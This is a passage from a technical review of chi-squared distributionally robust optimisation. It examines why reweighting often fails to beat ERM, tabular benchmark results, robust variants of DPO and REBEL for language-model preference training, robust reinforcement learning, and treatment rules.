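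Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove a formal version of this observation in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They consider every method that minimises a weighted average of the losses, including methods that change the weights at each step. This class includes ERM, group DRO and chi-squared DRO.

The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector, and reweighting changes only the size of that multiple. Gradient descent can therefore move the parameters only along combinations of the input vectors. If these vectors are linearly independent, exactly one point reachable from a given start fits all the examples. Gradient descent that drives the training error to zero from that start must end there, however the examples are weighted.

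Zhai and colleagues illustrate this by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of digits, five zeros and a one. The model converged to the same parameters under ERM, fixed weights that balance the two digits, and group DRO.

They prove similar results in two other settings:

- A very wide neural network with squared loss gives almost the same prediction on any new input after reweighting as after ERM. The difference shrinks to zero as the width grows.
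- A linear classifier with logistic loss converges to the same boundary under any such reweighting, namely the one that leaves the largest margin between the classes.

The proofs assume that the weight of every example converges to a positive value, which guarantees that training reaches a perfect fit. Chi-squared DRO may violate this assumption, because a large ball gives the easiest examples zero weight. For linear regression, the violation matters only if it prevents a perfect fit, because the solution is the same for any weights if the training error reaches zero.

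With a fixed positive threshold, the argument does not apply for another reason. Training stops before the fit is perfect, at a point that can depend on the weights. The theorem therefore does not show that the result is the same as ERM's, though the result is not necessarily better.

Regularisation can also separate the methods, but only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues add a penalty on the squared distance from the starting parameters. For wide networks with squared loss, they prove that if the training error still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most about √ε. In the six-digit test, a penalty strength of 0.1 did not change where the three methods ended, while a strength of 10 led to three different solutions and left some training error.

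Stopping early has a similar effect, because it leaves some losses for the weights to act on. Zhai and colleagues accept that reweighting with early stopping can beat ERM on some easy tasks. The gain on CelebA may well depend on early stopping, since the *DORO* experiments chose the best epoch on validation data. But Zhai and colleagues also cite two large benchmark studies in which robust methods rarely improved on ERM in realistic applications, even with early stopping. Those studies covered methods that use known groups or domains rather than chi-squared balls.

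The theorem's main limitation is that it applies to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models, while practical networks also learn new features during training. It also does not cover models that cannot fit their training data, such as those trained on COMPAS, where no model predicts rearrest perfectly. DRO did poorly there as well, so overparameterisation and label noise are both reasons why DRO can fail.

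If a model fits all the training data, Zhai and colleagues suggest three ways to change what determines the solution: using more data or a better pretrained starting point, requiring larger margins for smaller groups, or using a loss that falls more slowly for confident predictions, so that the weights continue to influence the decision boundary.

### Benchmarks on tabular data

Theory doesn't establish how often these problems occur in practice. The eight-dataset study by Gardner and colleagues compares robust networks with trees, but it also allows a more direct test of the objective by comparing the same type of network trained with ERM and with chi-squared DRO. The table gives the highest worst-group accuracy, in per cent, that each method reached in its search.

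| Dataset | ERM network | Chi-squared DRO network | LightGBM (trees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (2018 census survey) | 79.1 | 64.1 | 79.8 |
| Public health insurance | 73.8 | 68.3 | 74.5 |
| Adult (1994 census income) | 81.4 | 70.7 | 83.7 |
| Diabetes | 85.4 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| Crime | 78.7 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| COMPAS | 71.5 | 67.6 | 71.8 |
| German credit | 75.0 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| University grades | 72.1 | 61.0 | 73.9 |

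ERM did better on five of the eight datasets, by 4 to 15 points. DRO's largest gain was on German credit, which has only 1,000 records. Poor model selection cannot explain these results, because the table shows the best model from each search. The search for DRO was also larger, covering seven ball sizes between 0.01 and 0.6 for each of the 405 network configurations used for ERM.

Failed optimisation is a more plausible explanation. The smallest ball has a radius below about 0.35, whether those sizes are radii or values of α, and DRO with a small ball should come close to ERM. Results for DORO also suggest failed optimisation. Its chi-squared version reached 78.3% on the census survey, 14 points more than ordinary DRO. Yet the smallest ε in its search was 0.001, which is less than one example in a batch of 128, so some runs probably discarded nothing. The two methods used different code,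 which may explain much of the gap. The comparison shows that a careful user of published software can get poor results from chi-squared DRO, but it does not establish why.

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 methods on 15 tasks where the test data came from a different population than the training data. They included robust methods that trained standard networks against chi-squared and CVaR balls. The best tuned tree model lost 34 percentage points of accuracy when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly, but only 1.25 points when predicting income in a new region.

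No method consistently beat the baselines. Robust methods often had a smaller gap between accuracy on the old population and accuracy on the new one, but only because they did worse on the old one. A smaller gap is no benefit in itself, since a model that falls from 74% to 72% is worse on both populations than one that falls from 80% to 75%.

Accuracy on the original population and the change in how common each label was together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new population, so the choice of objective could explain little beyond its effect on original accuracy. However, the benchmark tests shifts beyond those a chi-squared ball covers, since a new school or region may bring pupils or workers unlike any in the training data. The same caveat applies to WhyShift, Liu and colleagues' comparison of 22 methods.

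The October 2026 paper *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* reports accuracy under both kinds of shift on income data from US states. When the training and test data came from the same state, average worst-group accuracy was 65.0% for chi-squared DRO, 63.7% for an ERM network and 66.1% for XGBoost, a tree method trained on the average loss. When the test data came from a different state, the figures were 60.9%, 62.6% and 64.3%. XGBoost did best in both tests. Chi-squared DRO beat the ERM network by 1.3 points within a state, which is the problem it was designed for, but trailed it by 1.7 points across states.

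This paper's proposed method returns to Hu and colleagues' idea of shared weights, but doesn't need group labels. It starts from a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables, which predicts a new case by comparing it with labelled examples. Within each class, the method clusters the training examples by the network's internal representation, then applies group DRO to the clusters. It adjusts only 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model, which control the attention from each new case to each labelled example.

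In a simulation with two minority groups of 5% each, the median share of a minority case's attention that fell on examples from its own group rose from 23% before training to 56% after. On five benchmarks, the method had higher average worst-group accuracy than the other methods that lacked true group labels. Its success depends on clusters that roughly match the groups that matter, and a good pretrained representation makes such clusters easier to find.

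### Choosing a model without group labels

Choosing α, ε and the stopping point may require group labels even when training does not. In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues used validation data with group labels to select the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. They also tried rules that need no labels, such as choosing the model with the highest average accuracy or the lowest CVaR, but none worked well.

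Each obvious rule for choosing a model has a weakness. Selecting by average accuracy would rule out DRO on CelebA, where its average is 11 points lower than ERM's although it does much better on the worst group. Selecting by the robust error rate wouldn't help, because Hu and colleagues prove that it ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. A tail loss such as CVaR gives a different ranking, but it can favour hedged predictions over accurate ones.

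Average accuracy can still be a reasonable guide to worst-group accuracy on some data. In Gardner and colleagues' tabular experiments, the median correlation between the two was 0.87. Label-free selection therefore works best where the two improve together, but DRO can also help least there.

Labelling groups in a validation set takes less work than labelling them in the whole training set, but rare groups still require many labels. If a group makes up 0.8% of the population, a random sample needs about 12,500 examples to include 100 of its members. At an accuracy of 68%, the standard error for those 100 is 4.7 percentage points, which is larger than DRO's gain over ERM on CivilComments and than all three of DORO's gains over DRO for the chi-squared ball. Choosing the best of many settings and epochs on such a small sample also favours those that scored well by chance, so the selected model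 needs a separate test set with its own group labels.

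## Chi-squared balls in preference training and reinforcement learning

In the benchmarks so far, a chi-squared ball changes how much each training example counts. A ball can also surround a single probability within an example, such as the chance that people prefer one answer to another, or the probabilities of an action's outcomes. The choice of what to surround determines how many thresholds a solver has to find and what kind of shift the training can guard against.

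### A ball around each preference label

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked the better one. Its loss on a pair is log(1 + e^(−h)). The margin h is proportional to the preferred answer's gain in log-probability over a fixed reference model, minus the other answer's gain.

Wrong or doubtful labels can mislead DPO. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a variant called DPO-PRO, which needs an estimate q of the probability that people prefer the first answer. The estimate can come from several people's votes or from repeated queries to a language model acting as judge. The ball around q contains every probability p with

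(p − q)² ≤ r q(1 − q)

Here r is the radius when the divergence is defined without the factor ½, so ρ = r/2. The formula follows from the definition of the divergence, because the likelihood ratio L is p/q for one label and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for the other.

The worst p moves away from the answer the model favours. It equals q − √(r q(1 − q)) if the model favours the first answer and q + √(r q(1 − q)) if it favours the second, clipped to [0, 1] to keep the weights non-negative. This is the mean-and-standard-deviation formula for a label with two values. With two outcomes, the radius fixes the weights directly, so there is no threshold to solve for or tune. Each pair's worst case depends on that pair alone, so minibatch gradients are unbiased at any batch size.

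Until the clipping takes effect, the robust loss equals the DPO loss plus √(r q(1 − q)) · |h|. This penalty grows with the size of the margin h and, for a given margin, is largest when opinion is evenly split. If the model could set each margin separately, DPO would make its predicted preference equal to q, and DPO-PRO would make it equal to the value in the ball closest to 50%.

| Estimated preference q | Prediction at r = 0.008 (ρ = 0.004) | At r = 0.03 (ρ = 0.015) | At r = 0.1 (ρ = 0.05) |
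|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 52% | 50% |
| 80% | 76% | 73% | 67% |
| 95% | 93% | 91% | 88% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row matters in practice because many datasets have only one vote per pair. Then q is 0 or 1, the ball contains only q, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε to keep some robustness, but every pair then gets the same penalty coefficient, however doubtful its label.

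DPO-PRO never moves weight from one pair to another, so it can't protect a minority of prompts that the model handles badly. Kim and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that developers control which prompts and answers they collect, whereas disagreement and error in the labels persist however much data they gather. A ball over examples gives a mislabelled pair more weight if its loss is high, while DPO-PRO makes the model less confident about pairs with uncertain labels.

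### What DPO-PRO does with reversed labels

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 preference pairs. They took the true preferences from a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score, and added noise by replacing q with (1 − a)q + a(1 − q). The baselines were DPO and DrDPO, which uses a KL ball over whole pairs. The table gives the percentage of generated answers that beat the dataset's preferred answer, first according to a reward model and then a language-model judge.

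| Method | No noise | a = 0.3 | a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| DrDPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, r = 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, r = 0.03 | 31.3 / 41.7 | 27.7 / 33.3 | 23.2 / 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, r = 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

In Kim and colleagues' reward-model results, both baselines beat all three versions of DPO-PRO at a = 0.3, although they write that DPO-PRO did best at every noise level. DPO-PRO's clearest advantage is at a = 0.6. That noise level turns a 90% preference into 42%, so every pair favours the wrong response, and every q lies between 40% and 60%. At r = 0.1 all of these balls contain 50%. The robust loss is then lowest when every margin is zero, as it already is in the reference model before DPO training starts. DPO-PRO does better here by learning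 less from misleading data, so the obvious comparison would be the model without any preference training, which was not one of the baselines.

Kim and colleagues fixed the three radii in advance and give no rule for choosing among them. When scored by the reward model, the smallest radius was best without noise and the largest was best at a = 0.6, so choosing a radius requires some idea of how noisy the labels are.

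They also tested DPO-PRO on a public-health task with r = 0.1. A language model had to turn instructions such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries" into formulas for allocating health workers' phone calls to mothers in India. DPO's win rate fell from 55.0% without added noise to 45.0% at a = 0.3, while DPO-PRO's rose from 35.3% to 63.9%. Corrupting the labels should not nearly double a method's win rate. Chance differences between runs or judgements may be large, so I would not read much into either result.

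### A ball over whole preference examples

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, put the ball around the distribution of whole examples, so a pair of answers can gain or lose weight. They build on REBEL, in which the language model writes two answers to a prompt and a reward model scores both. Training adjusts the language model so that the change in the first answer's log-probability, minus the change in the second's, is proportional to the difference between their rewards. The loss is the squared error of this fit. Each round uses new answers from the current model, so the centre of the ball moves during training.

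The chi-squared version solves for η on each batch by trying the individual losses and some boundary points and keeping the one that gives the lowest dual objective. It first collects the losses from all processors, because otherwise each processor would solve for its own η on a much smaller batch.

The dual that Sahu and Wells print has the multiplier √(2ρ), which should be √(1 + 2ρ). For ρ above 0.5, the printed formula is the correct dual for a smaller ball, of radius ρ − 0.5. For ρ below 0.5, it has no minimum because its value keeps falling as η falls, so the search returns the lowest candidate η whatever the losses are. If that candidate is the lowest loss in the batch, the effective ball can be far larger than the user intended. For model A, with loss 0.2 on 90% of examples and 2.0 on the rest, all the weight would go to the high-loss 10%, which should happen only at a radius of 4.5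 or more.

Sahu and Wells do not state ρ in the paper and refer readers to their code for the hyperparameters, so the size of the ball they used is unclear. Their proof for chi-squared uses the correct mean-and-standard-deviation formula and assumes that no weight reaches zero, so it does not apply to the algorithm as printed. It shows that the squared error of the learned parameters shrinks as 1/√n. They prove a faster rate of 1/n for KL and Wasserstein balls but only conjecture it for chi-squared.

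In their main comparison, Sahu and Wells trained two Llama models on one set of prompts and tested them on HH-RLHF, a separate dataset of human preferences. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which training moved the model towards the answer people preferred.

| Method | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 75.0 ± 1.4 |
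| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1 ± 1.4 | 76.9 ± 1.2 |
| REBEL, KL | 76.4 ± 1.3 | 77.3 ± 1.1 |
| REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

The chi-squared version beat ordinary REBEL by three points or more, but its lead over the KL version was less than one point and within the error bars. The comparison between divergences is also uneven, because the Wasserstein version replaces the ball with a penalty on gradients and the KL version fixes a temperature instead of a radius. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) found that a KL ball worked substantially worse with a fixed multiplier than with one that adapts during training.

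In a smaller test, Sahu and Wells trained GPT-2 on a reward that mixed anger and fear in the ratio 10:90, then varied the ratio on 64 held-out prompts. The chi-squared version's reward was the most stable as the ratio changed. A ball over training examples does not obviously contain this shift, since the new mixture changes the rewards themselves. At the first step of each round, the model has not yet changed, so each pair's loss is the squared difference between its two rewards. The pairs with the largest reward gaps therefore get the most weight, and these may include the reward model's worst mistakes.

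### A ball around every transition

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn rewards over time. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state, and the agent often learns these transition probabilities from a simulator. Robust reinforcement learning puts a ball around them in case the real environment differs from the simulator.

Let w be the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, discounted by a factor γ below 1. Since a high w is good, the worst case is now the lowest expected value in the ball. Substituting ℓ = −w into the dual and reversing the signs gives

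worst-case value = sup over η of { η − √(1 + 2ρ) · (E[(η − w)₊²])^½ }

The threshold η is now an upper limit, and the worst distribution gives zero probability to next states worth more than η. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 90% and to one worth 0 otherwise. At ρ = 0.125, the worst distribution raises the probability of the bad state from 10% to 25%, so the action's value falls from 9 to 7.5.

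If each state–action pair has its own ball, each also has its own threshold η. The thresholds depend on the values of the next states, which in turn depend on the worst cases that follow them. A solver therefore starts with guessed values, finds every threshold, updates the values and repeats. The values converge because γ is below 1.

A radius that looks small for one step can be large over a whole episode. If the worst distribution uses the full radius ρ at each of T steps, the mean squared likelihood ratio of the path is (1 + 2ρ)^T. Ten steps at ρ = 0.125 therefore give a radius of about 4.2 over paths. In the example, the chance of avoiding the bad outcome ten times in a row falls from 35% to 6%.

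Separate balls can also be unrealistic. Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a shop deciding how much stock to order. With a ball for each action, the worst case can combine low demand after a large order with high demand after a small one, although the order does not affect demand. They instead give each state one divergence budget, which its actions share. With A actions, and π(a) as the probability of choosing action a, the worst-case value of a state is

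sup over η₁, …, η_A of { Σ η_a − √(A(1 + 2ρ)) · (Σ E_a[(η_a − π(a)w)₊²])^½ }

Each action still has its own threshold, but the square root couples them. The shared budget gives the agent a reason to randomise, since an adversary can use the whole budget on an action that the agent always takes. The shared budget only partly solves the demand problem, because demand may still differ between actions as long as the total divergence stays within the budget.

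Li and colleagues also bound how many simulator samples are enough to learn the robust values to within ε. For S states and A actions, the total is of order

SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ · p_min · ε²)

up to logarithmic factors, where p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability. An earlier bound for chi-squared grew as S²A³ and became infinite as ρ approached zero, even though the problem then turns into ordinary reinforcement learning. The new bound works at every radius and grows only linearly in SA if p_min stays constant. The abstract leaves out p_min, however, and this factor can hide further growth. If an action can lead to any of the S states, p_min is at most 1/S, and the total again grows at least as S².

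Their experiments fit the theory but do not test this point. In the stock problem, with ρ = 1/6, the error fell as one over the square root of the sample size. In another test they varied the numbers of states and actions from 10 to 1,000, but each action led to at most two next states, so p_min did not shrink. The constants are also large. In a problem the size of their stock example, with 16 states, six actions, γ = 0.9, p_min = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the values lie between 0 and 10. Guaranteeing an error below 1 with 95% probability then takes about 95 million samples per state–action pair.

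Other results suggest that a larger ball makes learning harder. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that learning with chi-squared uncertainty never needs fewer samples than ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas learning with total-variation uncertainty sometimes does. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about large ρ for environments that mix a set of known models. These findings are compatible with a bound without ρ, because p_min can be arbitrarily small in the worst case.

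### Treatment rules and negative weights

A treatment rule makes one decision per person, so it needs only one ball, over people's characteristics. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* scores a rule by adding the treatment effect for each person it treats and subtracting it for each person it leaves untreated. For a small chi-squared ball, the worst-case average score is

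mean − √(2ρ · variance)

The underlying problem minimises over probability distributions, whose weights cannot be negative. The closed form does not enforce this constraint, so, as with losses, it is exact only while every weight stays non-negative. At larger radii it gives the best-served people negative weights and understates the worst-case score.

The paper proves a fast learning rate for chi-squared when ρ ≤ σ₀/(4√2 · M), where M bounds the size of the treatment effect and σ₀ is a lower bound on the standard deviation of its absolute value. This condition alone does not guarantee that the closed form is exact. Suppose treatment helps 99% of people by 0.5 and the other 1% by 1.0, and the rule treats everyone. With M = 1, the condition allows a radius up to 0.0088, but the closed form is exact only up to 0.0051. Anyone who uses the closed form therefore has to check the weights separately.

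The method gets its fast rate by estimating the dual variables λ and η for each candidate rule on one part of the data and comparing the rules on another. Using the same data for both steps causes an error of order 1/√n in the estimated worst case. With separate data, an error of order 1/√n in the dual variables changes the objective by only about 1/n, because the objective is flat at its optimum. The overall rate then lies between 1/√n and 1/n, and is faster when fewer people have treatment effects near zero.

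The theory does not cover the experiment, which used ρ = 0.4. The theory's condition can never allow a radius above 0.088, because a quantity between 0 and M has a standard deviation of at most M/2. The experiment simulated a welfare-to-work programme in which education increased the benefit of treatment in the training counties and reduced it in the test counties. Reweighting people's characteristics cannot reverse an effect in this way, so the ball did not contain the shift. CVaR performed best, and the paper does not single out chi-squared as an improvement over ordinary training. It leaves the choice of ρ open and suggests calibrating it on a small sample from the target population.

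### A chi-squared penalty is not a chi-squared ball

Some methods for language models use chi-squared divergence only to keep the trained model close to a reference model. They maximise the expected reward minus λ times the divergence between the two models' answers. With a pure chi-squared penalty, the solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by

(reward − η)₊ / λ

with one η for each prompt. This is the same formula as for the worst-case weights under a penalty, with rewards in place of losses. But here the learner chooses the new distribution to obtain higher rewards, whereas in DRO an adversary chooses it to cause higher losses. The penalty discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward on answers that the reference rarely gives. It does not prepare the model for a different mix of prompts or users.

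Sahu and Wells describe one such method, χPO, as regularisation in their review of earlier work, but later cite it as evidence that "χ² DRO" generalises broadly. The χPO results support chi-squared penalties on the policy but provide little evidence about training against a ball of data distributions.
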